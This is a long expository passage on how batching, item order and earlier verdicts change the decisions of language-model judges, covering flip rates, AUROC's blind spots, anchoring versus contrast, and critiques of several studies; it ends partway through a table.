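- For short answers, they graded students' work as incorrect, partially correct or correct. The decision was whether an answer was correct.
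- For star ratings, they guessed from the text of a Yelp review how many stars the customer had given. The decision was whether it was at least four.

The researchers made three independent random splits of each set of items into 80 prompts of 25. Each judge ran at temperature 0 and returned one digit per item, without explanations. Five judges had 4 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other four had 14 to 32 billion and did not rate reviews. All nine are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

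The last column gives the largest of the baselines described earlier, such as the effect of renaming the labels.

| Task | Size of judges (billion parameters) | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Largest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4–9 | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Harm | 14–32 | 8.4–14.6% | 2.6–5.5% |
| Short answers | 4–9 | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Short answers | 14–32 | 5.9–10.6% | 1.8–4.7% |
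| Star ratings | 4–9 | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

On the harm and short-answer tasks, moving items to a new batch changes 11 to 22 percent of the smaller judges' decisions and 6 to 15 percent of the larger judges'. Every judge's rate of change exceeds its largest baseline on both tasks, by at least 6.5 percentage points for the smaller judges and 4.2 for the larger ones, so random noise and sensitivity to wording can't explain the result. Decisions changed on the short-answer task even though the judges were told that each answer is graded on its own. Across six batches, between a quarter and half of the items got at least one decision that differed from the others.

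A new batch changes fewer decisions on average for the larger judges (10.1 percent) than for the smaller ones (14.8 percent), but on harm Qwen3-32B (14.6 percent) is hardly more stable than Qwen3-8B (15.5 percent). None of the nine judges is close to the strongest commercial models, which may be more or less sensitive to the batch.

These figures include every effect of a shared prompt, not only anchoring on earlier scores. A flip rate also doesn't show whether later scores move toward or away from earlier ones. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of research proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 percent that came right after an acceptance.

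### Why the usual quality check misses it

Developers often check a judge with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge scores a random positive item, such as a comment that people consider hateful, above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the five smaller judges graded items in batches instead of one at a time, their AUROC on harm and short answers changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

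For the four larger judges, AUROC on harm was higher by between 0.011 and 0.057 when they graded comments in batches. When they rate comments one at a time, they give many of them the same rating, and the ties lower AUROC. A team that checked only AUROC would approve batch grading for these judges, even though 8 to 15 percent of their harm decisions change from one random batch to another.

AUROC also does not depend on the cutoff for flagging a comment. Gemma-4, one of the smaller judges, flagged 49 percent of comments when it graded them one at a time and 31 percent when it graded them in batches, while its AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.835.

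Decisions on star ratings are stable because the task is easy. When the judges grade items alone, their AUROC is 0.96 on this task, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two. The number of stars still changes for 16 to 21 percent of reviews, but most of these changes are between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cutoff, such as four and five stars.

Decisions change only somewhat less often when the judge is sure about an item. On harm and short answers, Xie and Alanwar call a judge unsure about an item if it gives a positive decision a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when grading the item alone. Decisions on these items change between two random batches 14 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the judge and the task, compared with 6 to 21 percent for items the judge is sure about.

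### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things at once for an item: its position in the prompt (slot), which 24 other items share the prompt (membership), and the sequence in which those 24 appear (order). Xie and Alanwar separate the three with four conditions, each changing a different combination. The last column averages their results for the five smaller judges on harm and short answers.

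| Condition | Order | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item stays, neighbours move | new | same | same | 10.8% |
| Whole batch in a new order | new | new | same | 13.6% |
| Item stays, neighbours replaced | new | same | new | 13.1% |
| New random batch | new | new | new | 14.8% |

A new batch differs from a reordered batch only in its membership, so membership adds 14.8 − 13.6 = 1.2 points. The slot adds 14.8 − 13.1 = 1.7 points. Order alone accounts for 10.8 of the 14.8 points, almost three quarters. The remaining 1.1 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of an item's slot depends on its neighbours.

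Flip rates can be subtracted here because half the flip rate equals the variance that the changed factors contribute to a yes-or-no decision. These variances add up because the experiment draws order, slot and membership independently.

The neighbours' content may matter more than the small share for membership suggests. Reordering a batch puts a different text, and usually a different verdict, just before the item, and the calculation counts that as an effect of order. The share for membership includes only what would remain after averaging over every possible order of the same 25 items. The figure for order also includes numerical noise, because every condition involves a fresh run.

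The researchers kept the items in five chosen slots fixed while most of their neighbours moved. Only 4.0 percent of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 percent in the other four. Earlier verdicts may explain the difference, since the first verdict has none to anchor on. It could also be due to the texts themselves, because a language model reads from left to right and the texts that follow can't affect how it reads the first one.

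### Why small shifts in scores flip many decisions

Suppose a judge scores each item on a continuous scale and outputs "yes" if the score is above a cutoff. The scores vary mostly because the items differ, but partly because of the context around each item. Let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the context.

A new context typically moves a score by an amount proportional to the standard deviation of the context's effect, the square root of its variance. A decision flips only if the score moves farther than its distance from the cutoff. For small moves, the number of items that close to the cutoff is proportional to the size of the move, so the flip rate grows with the square root of D.

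If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cutoff is at the median, so that half of all decisions are positive, the exact result is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

When the context accounts for 1 percent of the variance in scores, 4.5 percent of decisions flip. When it accounts for 10 percent, 14.4 percent flip. Halving the flip rate requires cutting the variance from the context to about a quarter of its previous level.

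Fewer decisions flip when the cutoff is far from the median, because fewer scores are near the cutoff. If a tenth of the items are positive, a 1 percent share flips about 2 percent of decisions. Half of these flips are from positive to negative, so about one in ten positive items changes to negative.

AUROC, by contrast, falls in proportion to D itself. If context supplies 10 percent of the variance among items with the same human label, a judge's AUROC falls from 0.80 by only about 0.012. A validation study can therefore miss a change that affects one decision in seven.

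Anchoring too weak to notice in the average scores could still change many decisions, as the mixing rule from the worked example illustrates. Suppose each score is 0.9 times the value it would have alone plus 0.1 times the score of a random neighbour. The neighbour then accounts for 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.2 percent of the variance, which flips 5 percent of decisions when the cutoff is the median. If the neighbour's weight is 0.3, it accounts for 16 percent of the variance and flips 18 percent of decisions.

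On harm and short answers, Xie and Alanwar estimate D at 0.06 to 0.24 for the smaller judges. If anchoring on one earlier score were the only cause, that score's weight would be between 0.20 and 0.36. The actual weight is probably lower because other effects also contribute to D. Of the variance that D measures, order accounts for 42 to 69 percent, the slot for 9 to 32 percent, and membership for 15 percent on average. A follow-up with nine orders of every batch gives a more precise range for membership of 11 to 22 percent.

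The model assumes a normal distribution, which works fairly well. When the model is fitted to pairs of conditions, it predicts how many items get mixed decisions over six batches with an average error of 0.4 points. The model is only approximate, since the estimate of D on harm changes by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 depending on where the researchers put the cutoff.

### Screening research papers

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found similar flip rates with better-known models. Screening for a systematic review means deciding from titles and abstracts which of hundreds or thousands of candidate studies to include. The researchers compared screening one study per prompt with screening batches of 20 in five software engineering reviews. Batching changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of decisions for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3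 to 14.0 percent for GPT-5-mini.

In one review, Llama's F2-score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it graded studies in batches, even though most of the decisions that changed went from right to wrong. The F2-score combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, because missing a relevant study is worse than reading an irrelevant one. Of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became right because Llama now included relevant studies it had previously excluded. The other 85 became wrong because Llama now included 72 irrelevant studies and excluded 13 relevant ones.

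The direction of the changes depended on the review. Where at most 17 percent of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where about half were relevant, batching lowered that share by 25.3 points. Llama may drift toward including a moderate share of the studies in a batch, but the evidence includes only one balanced review, and Hida and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

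Each condition was run only once, with one arrangement of the batches, so noise was not measured directly. This is a minor problem for Llama, because adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the batch prompt changed none of its 6,642 decisions. The same sentence changed 0.9 to 9.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so a good part of its flip rate may come from noise or from the different wording of the batch prompt.

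### Reordered search results

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that grade search results. For each query, the model graded 100 documents in prompts of 20, and the system kept every document that scored above a fixed cutoff. The researchers repeated this for ten random orders of the 100 documents.

Five versions of Qwen3-4B with different training ranked documents about equally well, scoring within 0.010 of each other on nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality for the ten highest-ranked documents. But when each version graded the same documents in two different orders, the two sets it kept had an average overlap of only 0.66 to 0.84. The overlap is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of ten that share eight have an overlap of 0.67. Noise explains little of the difference,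 because regrading the documents in the same order reproduced 98.5 percent of the set.

GPT-5.4 ranked documents better than any of the five, yet its sets overlapped by only 0.71. Its grades also vary when the order stays the same, and the researchers did not measure how much this lowers the overlap. They also had the models pick passages for a second model that answers questions. Reordering the same passages changed the answer 22 percent of the time when an untrained Qwen3-4B picked them and 9 percent when GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 gives many passages equal grades, and its figure rises to 20 percent if the system breaks these ties by input order.

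Ordinary anchoring cannot explain these changes for the Qwen models, because their input contains no real earlier grades. The software supplies a finished answer with "Grade: 0" in every slot, then uses the model's probabilities to determine which grade it would have given there. Only GPT-5.4 wrote its own grades.

Xie and Alanwar describe a similar case, in which a commercial model that moderates Chinese comments reads sixteen at a time but answers for each one separately. Grouping the comments by topic instead of keeping their original order changed 6.7 percent of decisions on one test set and 8.7 percent on the other. Repeating the same batches changed less than 2 percent, though rewording the rubric changed nearly as many as regrouping did. A shared prompt can therefore change decisions even when the model has no earlier verdict to anchor on.

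However, visible grades affect the ranking even when they contain no information about the documents. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced the placeholder "Grade: 0" with "Grade: 3" in every slot, the untrained Qwen model's nDCG@10 fell from 0.369 to 0.201.

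## When later scores move away from earlier ones

An experimenter has to control which items come first in a batch to find out whether later scores move toward earlier ones or away from them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, where judges graded how relevant documents were to a query, a routine task in search-engine research. Most of the judges gave a document a lower score when it followed highly relevant documents than when it followed irrelevant ones.

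### The same documents after good and bad ones

The researchers used ten queries from a public test collection in which human assessors had graded each document from 0 to 3. In each of 20 trials per query, they drew four or eight documents with a human grade of 2. They put these after a run of grade-3 documents in one prompt and after a run of grade-0 documents in another. The judge returned a score for every document in the prompt. The instructions defined each grade in absolute terms, so a judge that followed them would score the later documents the same in both prompts.

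The table shows how much lower the later documents scored after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. Each figure is an average of the published results for the ten queries. The brackets give the number of queries with a statistically significant effect in this direction.

| Judge | 4 first, 4 later | 4 first, 8 later | 8 first, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 (8) | 0.38 (8) | 0.56 (9) |
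| GPT-4 | 0.59 (9) | 0.50 (9) | 0.77 (10) |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.39 (8) | 0.17 (6) | 0.13 (4) |
| LLaMa2-70B | 0.39 (8) | 0.02 (2) | −0.05 (2) |

Chen and colleagues count nine queries, instead of ten, that follow the usual pattern for GPT-4 in the largest batches. They mark the tenth as a reversal, although its average score is also lower after relevant documents (1.80) than after irrelevant ones (1.97).

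The shift of half a point or more for the two GPT models is large on a four-level scale. For example, on a query about how long a flea's life cycle is, GPT-3.5 gave the later documents an average score of 1.84 after eight irrelevant documents and 0.61 after eight highly relevant ones. A score of 1 means that a document seems related to the query but doesn't answer it, and 0 means that it is unrelated.

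LLaMa2-70B is a clear exception to the abstract's description of the effect as independent of the model and the batch. In the largest batches, it scored later documents significantly higher after relevant documents for five queries and significantly lower for two, so its average effect was near zero because effects in opposite directions offset each other. The researchers suggest that anchoring may explain the reversal, but did not test this. The effect also depends on the query. For one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 gave higher scores after relevant documents in both of the smaller batch sizes.

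The significance tests make the evidence for individual queries look stronger than it is. For a query about exons, only 15 documents had grade 2, so the 160 scores per condition in the largest batches came from scoring each document about eleven times. The agreement across queries is more convincing, at least for the GPT models. Random noise in the scores is an unlikely explanation, because it would not consistently favour one condition.

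In the largest batches, GPT-4 gave the later documents an average score of 1.29 after relevant documents and 2.06 after irrelevant ones. It isn't clear whether the relevant documents lowered the scores or the irrelevant ones raised them, because GPT-4 didn't also score the later documents alone. The 2.06 average is closer to the human grade of 2, but the irrelevant documents may still have raised it, since GPT-4 might have scored the later documents below 2 on their own.

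All four judges date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. The paper also uses "GPT-4" and "GPT-4o" interchangeably, so it is unclear which one the researchers tested.

### Personality prompts as a remedy

The researchers call the effect threshold priming, after an earlier finding that human assessors who first see poor documents grade later ones more generously. Psychologists have linked some personality traits, such as openness, to a weaker priming effect in people. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether prompting a judge to imitate a certain personality makes it less susceptible to priming. They had another model write ten such instructions, one for a high level and one for a low level of each of five traits.

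The judges were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, so this study also provides little evidence about current models. In describing the setup, the researchers report 39 queries, but the 15 and 34 from the two test collections add up to 49. They tested eight configurations, combining four batch sizes with later documents of grade 1 or 2. In each, they measured the absolute difference between the later documents' average score when those documents followed relevant ones and when they followed irrelevant ones.

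For each personality, the paper reports the number of configurations in which this gap was smaller than in the default condition, which had no personality, but not how large the default gap was. These counts add up to 27 of 80 comparisons for GPT-3.5, 49 for Llama 3 70B and 60 for Llama 3 8B. If the personality prompts made no difference, the gap would be smaller in about 40 by chance. The prompts therefore seem to have helped Llama 3 8B fairly often, but made GPT-3.5 worse more often than better.

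No personality reduced the gap in every configuration for every judge. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight configurations for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent across judges, reducing the gap in six of eight configurations for each. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because all ten personalities are compared with the same default result. If the default gap in a configuration was large by chance, most of the personalities would look more effective than they are.

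Even a real reduction in the gap would not necessarily mean better judging. A judge that gives every document a 2 has no gap, and an "agreeable" judge might have a very small one because it gives nearly everything a high score. The researchers did not test accuracy, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. They also did not test a control instruction of similar length that assigned no personality, so any extra text might have had the same effect.

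### Scoring relative to the range

In people, psychologists have long explained such effects by the range of things a person is judging. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in the 1960s, treats a rating as a compromise between two tendencies. As Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) summarise it, people use equal parts of the rating scale for equal parts of the range of stimuli, but they also try to use each part of the scale equally often. In a simple form,

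rating = w × R + (1 − w) × F

where R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the context, F is its rank as a share of the way up the list, and w is the weight on the range. All three go from 0 to 1, and the result then has to be stretched to the rating scale.

The theory predicts a strong contrast for documents with grade 2. They are the worst in the batch when they follow documents with grade 3, so R is 0, and the best when they follow documents with grade 0, so R is 1. A judge that used only the range would score them 0 and 3 respectively. With four documents of each kind, a judge that used only ranks would score them about 0.6 and 2.4. GPT-4's gap of 0.59 is much smaller than either predicted gap, so the definitions in the prompt, or what GPT-4 had learned about relevance in training, must have limited the effect.

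The rank part also predicts a smaller gap when the later documents outnumber the first ones, because more of the documents in the batch are then tied. Both GPT models had their smallest gap with four documents first and eight later, but the Llama models did not.

More recent evidence that language models use the range comes from a different kind of rating. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted curves in which the rating grows with the amount raised to a power. If the power is 1, the rating is proportional to the amount, and if it is lower, each extra pound adds less to the rating than the one before.

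GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts in three conditions. When each amount had its own prompt, the power relating ratings to amounts was about 0.16 to 0.20. It rose to 0.34 to 0.56 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and to 0.87 to 0.98 when it rated all the amounts together. With a power of 0.2, a £1 win gets 61 percent of the rating of a £12 win, but with a power of 0.95 it gets only 9 percent. Small wins were therefore rated lower relative to large ones when the model could compare them. The same pattern appeared when the outcomes were percentage changes in a stock price.

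These were feelings about money, not judgments of texts, and an amount of money, unlike an essay, has an obvious place in a range. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that relative scoring was only a quirk of older models.

### Avoiding streaks

Contrast can also come from the earlier decisions themselves. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of experienced decision-makers in settings where the previous case should not have mattered:

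- US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one.
- Loan officers in a field experiment in India reversed up to 9 percent of their decisions because of the order of the applications. This was the figure for officers with moderate approval rates who had no strong incentive to be accurate.
- Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

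The gambler's fallacy is the belief that streaks are less likely than they are. An asylum judge who has just approved a strong case may expect the next one to be weak before reading it. Another explanation is contrast, where the next case looks weaker by comparison with the strong one. The gambler's fallacy depends on the previous decision, whereas contrast depends on the quality of the previous case. Researchers studying asylum and loan decisions found that the previous case's measured quality had no further effect once they accounted for the previous decision. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but they could not rule out contrast because their measures of quality were imperfect.

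The distinction matters for language models because earlier verdicts alone could push later scores toward them or away from them. Earlier numbers may attract the next number, but a judge that has learned from human text to avoid streaks may also answer "no" because it has just answered "yes". Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to accept more research proposals after a rejection, which is consistent with avoiding streaks but also with comparing the proposals to each other.

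### How contrast and anchoring combine

Contrast with the earlier texts and anchoring on the earlier scores can occur together, and psychologists have measured both at once in people. In an experiment by Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, 25 students rated the attractiveness of faces one after another on a scale from 1 to 8. The researchers predicted each rating from the current face, the previous face and the previous rating. For the faces they used average scores from a separate group of raters. With the average coefficients, the equation is

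rating = constant + 1.09 × current face + 0.21 × previous rating − 0.23 × previous face

Ratings moved toward the previous rating and away from the attractiveness of the previous face. These effects nearly cancel. If the previous face is one point more attractive, its own rating is about 1.09 points higher, which raises the next rating by 0.21 × 1.09 = 0.23. The face itself lowers the next rating by about the same amount. An experimenter who varied only the previous face would conclude that it has almost no influence.

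However, a rater whose generosity drifts slowly could produce the same coefficients without any contrast. A high rating for a plain face would then show that the rater was being generous, which would predict a high rating for the next face too. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Pegors and colleagues (2015) that is less vulnerable to this problem. Its participants alternated between rating the darkness of a person's hair and the attractiveness of a face, so the previous number had little to do with the previous face's attractiveness. Attractiveness ratings still moved toward the previous hair rating and away from the previous face's attractiveness.

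In the relevance experiment, one prompt begins with highly relevant documents and the other with irrelevant ones. The judge normally scores the relevant ones higher, so the earlier texts and their scores change together. GPT-4's gap of 0.59 could come from a contrast effect of 0.59 with no anchoring, or from a contrast effect of 1.2 partly offset by anchoring of 0.6. In LLaMa2-70B's largest batches, the two effects might nearly cancel on average while one or the other is stronger for individual queries.

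### A design that would separate them

To separate the effects, a researcher can plant scores for the first documents at the start of the judge's answer, much as Xie and Alanwar do, but with documents that are all highly relevant or all irrelevant instead of random neighbours. Crossing two sets of texts with two sets of scores gives four conditions. The averages in this example are invented:

| First documents | High planted scores | Low planted scores |
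|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant | 2.3 | 1.7 |

High planted scores raise the later scores by 0.6 when the texts are the same, which is anchoring. Relevant texts lower the later scores by 1.2 when the planted scores are the same, which is contrast. The original experiment compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so its difference of −0.6 combines both effects. If the effect of the scores depended on the texts, the difference between columns would vary by row.

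Two of the four conditions contain obviously wrong scores, such as a 0 for a document that answers the query exactly. A judge may treat such a score as evidence of a very strict standard and lower its next score. This would look like attraction to the earlier number, although the judge would be following an apparent rule. Borderline documents avoid this problem because a 1 and a 2 are both believable for them. Jones, Love and Maddox used the same principle with people. In their task, every stimulus could belong to any category, so they could vary the previous category while keeping the previous stimulus the same.

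Many commercial models don't let users write the start of the answer. With these models, a researcher can include the first documents but ask for scores only for the later ones. If the later scores are still lower after relevant documents, the texts alone can cause contrast. Comparing this gap with the one in the ordinary batch gives a rough estimate of what the written scores add, although the changed instructions may also have some effect.

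## A conversation that already holds many verdicts

When a judge evaluates many items in one conversation, it sees each new item after all the earlier items and verdicts. Temkit's study, the largest so far of such conversations, gives good evidence that earlier verdicts change later answers, but contradictory evidence about the direction of the change.

### Twelve models and three yes-or-no questions

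The first version, from May 2026, covers 11 models. A June version adds a twelfth, for a total of 84,088 answers. The models include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open-weight models. They judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had seven clearly good test items, seven clearly bad ones and seven borderline ones.

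Each item appeared in a clean conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. The answers in those turns were all correct, and were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or balanced. Each model judged each item ten times per condition, at temperature 1.

Temkit measures the influence of a history with a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | clean conversation)

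The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced one. If a model rejects a comment in six of ten clean runs and eight of ten runs after a mostly-"no" history, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. A positive score after a one-sided history means the model moved toward the majority.

The average score in the May version was −0.052. Cohen's d was −0.17 in both versions, with a 95 percent interval of −0.21 to −0.13 that allows for the repeated use of the same items. This d is the average bias score divided by the standard deviation of the bias scores, so it is not comparable with the d that Kapetanovic and colleagues use.

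The share of changed decisions is easier to interpret. Temkit groups the ten runs of one model on one item, after one type and length of history, into a cell. In 15.3 percent of cells, the model's usual answer differed from its usual answer in the clean conversation. Chance can explain only a small part of this. In about 88 percent of the cells with enough readable answers, the model had answered the item the same way in every clean run, and a usual answer that stable rarely changes by chance.

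The effect was larger on items where the model's answer was uncertain. Where roughly three or more of the ten clean runs disagreed with the rest, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 where all ten agreed. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the bias score, but this is weaker evidence because if a model answers "yes" half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even if the history has no effect.

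### Which way the answers moved

Temkit concludes that models move toward the majority of the earlier verdicts, and more strongly after "no" than after "yes". But the published formula gives a different result when applied to the averages in the May version, as the table shows.

| History | Average bias score | Temkit's reading | Change in "yes" answers by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.107 | Toward "no" | +10.7 points |
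| Balanced | −0.097 | Toward "no" | +9.7 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.049 | Toward "yes" | +4.9 points |

When the history is mostly "no", the target answer is "no", so a score of −0.107 means that "no" became 10.7 percentage points less common. The June version changes this score to −0.113 but still treats it as a move toward "no". The paper is also inconsistent about the sign, defining positive scores as conforming but describing negative scores as conforming in the caption of the chart that compares the models.

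An appendix suggests that the scores were calculated with the formula as published. If Temkit had instead calculated the change in "yes" answers for every history, the three scores would fit the reading in the table, and the paper's conclusion could be right even though its formula was wrong. But the appendix lists the five borderline comments with the largest scores for GPT-4.1 Nano after ten mostly-"no" turns, including an angry demand for a refund. The model rejected all five in every clean run and accepted them in every run after the history. Their listed score is −1.00, exactly what the published formula gives for a complete change from "no" to "yes", and the appendix describes these cases as moves away from the majority.

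The token-probability test also supports the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano reviewed code, and Temkit recorded the probability that its answer would begin with "Yes". In the clean conversation, this probability averaged 0.13, which is strict for a set in which a third of the items are clearly good. It rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories, with either 5 or 50 earlier turns. The test covers only one model and one task, but it doesn't depend on the bias score or on software that classifies written answers.

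If the formula is right, all three kinds of history made the models more lenient, and mostly-"no" histories had the largest effect. It would also mean that "yes" was 5.8 points more common after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one, which is contrast rather than anchoring. The difference is larger for borderline items. Under the formula, regression coefficients in the June version imply that "yes" became 20.7 points more common after mostly-"no" histories, 16.1 points after balanced ones and 3.9 points after mostly-"yes" ones.

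In the code task, a mostly-"no" history may raise "yes" answers by making mediocre code look better. Such a history consists largely of terrible programs, with passwords written into the code or obvious security holes. Similarly, a moderately relevant document gets a higher score after irrelevant ones. Balanced histories might instead raise "yes" answers by showing a strict judge examples of code that deserves approval.

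Temkit also splits the items by whether the majority of the history matched the item's correct answer. The average score was +0.051 when it did and −0.110 when it didn't. Temkit interprets the negative score as resistance, with the model sticking to the evidence in the item, but a model that only resisted the history would score zero. A negative score means the models moved away from the wrong majority, which is a move toward the correct answer when only two answers are possible. So in both cases the models agreed with the labels more often after a history. This doesn't prove that they judged better, because all borderline items are labeled "yes" by convention, and a more lenient model would also agree with those labels more often.

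The same problem affects the headline figure. It counts a rise in "yes" answers as positive after mostly-"yes" histories and as negative after the other two, so the effects partly cancel. If "yes" rose by 10 points after every history, the average score would be only −0.033. This also makes models hard to compare. GPT-4.1 Nano has a d of −0.34, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have −0.17, but a score closer to zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model changed fewer answers. The paper calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because its d is +0.19, but under the paper's own definition the model would be conforming on average.

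The summary that accompanies Temkit's released data is based on an earlier draft and describes answers moving toward the majority regardless of an item's correct answer. The paper has since dropped that claim for items whose correct answer contradicts the majority. The data file lists the type of history and the model's answer for every run, so counting the "yes" answers after each type would show which way the answers move. Until someone publishes that count, the study is good evidence that a history changes answers, but not that models conform to the majority.

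It is also unclear whether the models became more lenient or preferred the word "yes". Temkit also asked two models whether the same code should be rejected, so that "yes" meant rejection. This could separate the two explanations, but the published comparison covers only the sizes of the shifts after each kind of history, not their directions. With 21 items, none of the differences in size was significant.

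### Five turns or fifty, early or late

The effect did not grow with the length of the history. The correlation between the number of turns and the bias score was 0.001, and the average score was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit infers that a model recognises the pattern of verdicts within a few turns and that further turns add nothing.

To test whether the position of the one-sided turns matters, Temkit placed five of them at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout. The other 45 turns were balanced. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then judged code.

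| History | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Five one-sided turns at the start of 50 | −0.36 |
| Five at the end of 50 | −0.39 |
| Five spread over 50 | −0.38 |
| Five one-sided turns and no others | −0.32 |
| Fifty one-sided turns | −0.39 |

Temkit concludes that any five one-sided turns are enough to produce the full effect. But the test did not include a conversation of 50 balanced turns for comparison. In the main experiment, balanced histories had almost the same average score as mostly-"no" ones. A history with five mostly-"no" turns and 45 balanced ones is also only about 54 percent "no". The five turns may therefore have little effect in any position.

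The flat result for length has the same weakness. If a model becomes more lenient after seeing a few examples, whatever their verdicts, five turns could be enough to produce the effect even if the model doesn't recognize a majority. The experiment has no histories shorter than five turns, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect appears.

The balanced histories also consist entirely of judgments, so their effect could come from the earlier judgments or from having any conversation before the item. A control with filler turns that contain no judgments would separate these explanations. If small talk of the same length changes the answers as much as a list of verdicts does, the verdicts are not the cause. The May version of the paper lists this missing control as future work.

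### Answers that the software could not read

The models could write up to 100 tokens, and software then classified each answer as "yes" or "no". In the June version, the software could not classify 7.1 percent of the answers, often because the model had written that the decision depended on something. The failure rate was 28 percent for Qwen3 30B and 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also higher in clean conversations (9.7 percent) than after a history (6.3 to 7.4 percent), so a comparison of the two might be biased even if the software classified every other answer correctly.

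Temkit calculates how much this could matter by assigning all the unreadable answers first to shrink the effect as much as possible, then to increase it as much as possible. The overall d is −0.03 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. Neither case is realistic, since the unreadable answers would all have to favour the same conclusion. But the size of the effect is much less certain than the narrow interval around −0.17 suggests.

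The classification rules also affected the result. The first version of the software checked for "no" before "yes" when an answer was unclear, and it had more patterns for recognising "no". When Temkit made the rules symmetrical, 1,643 answers changed from "no" to "yes", and d moved from −0.14 to −0.17. The token-probability test avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities for the first token. A pipeline that requires a one-word or single-digit answer would also avoid most of it.

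### Admissions decisions in different orders

*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that is closer to ordinary use because the history contains the model's own decisions. The model acts as an admissions officer and decides on invented student profiles one at a time, with all the earlier profiles and decisions kept in the conversation. The researchers repeat the process with the same students in different orders to see whether a student's chances depend on who came before.

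The design follows work on people by Echterhoff et al. (2022), who compared human decisions on college applications and product reviews with the predictions of a statistical classifier that has no memory of earlier cases. The more negative decisions a reviewer had made in a row, the less confident the classifier was about the reviewer's next decision. The researchers took this as a sign that people's recent decisions influence their next ones.

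For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues measure how far each student's admission rate across the orders is from the model's overall admission rate. They use a normalised Euclidean distance, but with only two possible decisions it simplifies to

distance = |rᵢ − r|

where rᵢ is the share of orders in which student i gets in and r is the overall admission rate. They average this over all students and interpret a higher value as more confidence. If a model admits 30 percent of students overall, a student it admits in every order has a distance of 0.7. A student it admits in 30 percent of the orders has a distance of zero.

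The average depends on both how many students the model admits and how consistent it is. A perfectly consistent model has an average distance of 2r(1 − r), which is 0.5 if it admits half of the students but only 0.18 if it admits a tenth. If another model admits half of the students in three quarters of the orders and the other half in one quarter, its average is 0.25, so it looks more confident than the perfectly consistent model that admits a tenth. The flip rate between two orders would be a better way to compare models.

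A second difficulty is that the example prompt gives the program's typical admission rate, 30 percent. If a model takes this as a limit on places, it might become stricter after admitting three students in a row, which would be a sensible use of the history rather than a bias. Content moderation normally has no such limit, so results from admissions may not carry over to it.

Reordering the students changes both the earlier profiles and the earlier decisions. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) adapts the test to control the earlier decision. In each pair of students, the first profile comes with a decision to admit or reject, and the model then decides on the second student. If both profiles stay the same while the first decision changes, any systematic difference in the second decision must come from the first.

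### Long conversations without judgments

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models answer science questions, not how they judge. Before each of 198 difficult, four-option multiple-choice questions, the researchers placed either ordinary conversations between users and chatbots or a series of quiz questions with answers. The paper reports accuracy losses of up to 73 percent, and Temkit cites this result to support using a clean conversation for every item.

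Most of the largest losses had another cause, the distance between the instructions and the question. One version of the quiz experiment gave the instructions only at the very beginning, up to 64,000 tokens before the question. Another version repeated them just before the question. The table compares accuracy with no history and with histories of 64,000 tokens, where the quiz questions came from non-science subjects.

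| Model | No history | Ordinary chat | Quiz, instructions only at the top | Quiz, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
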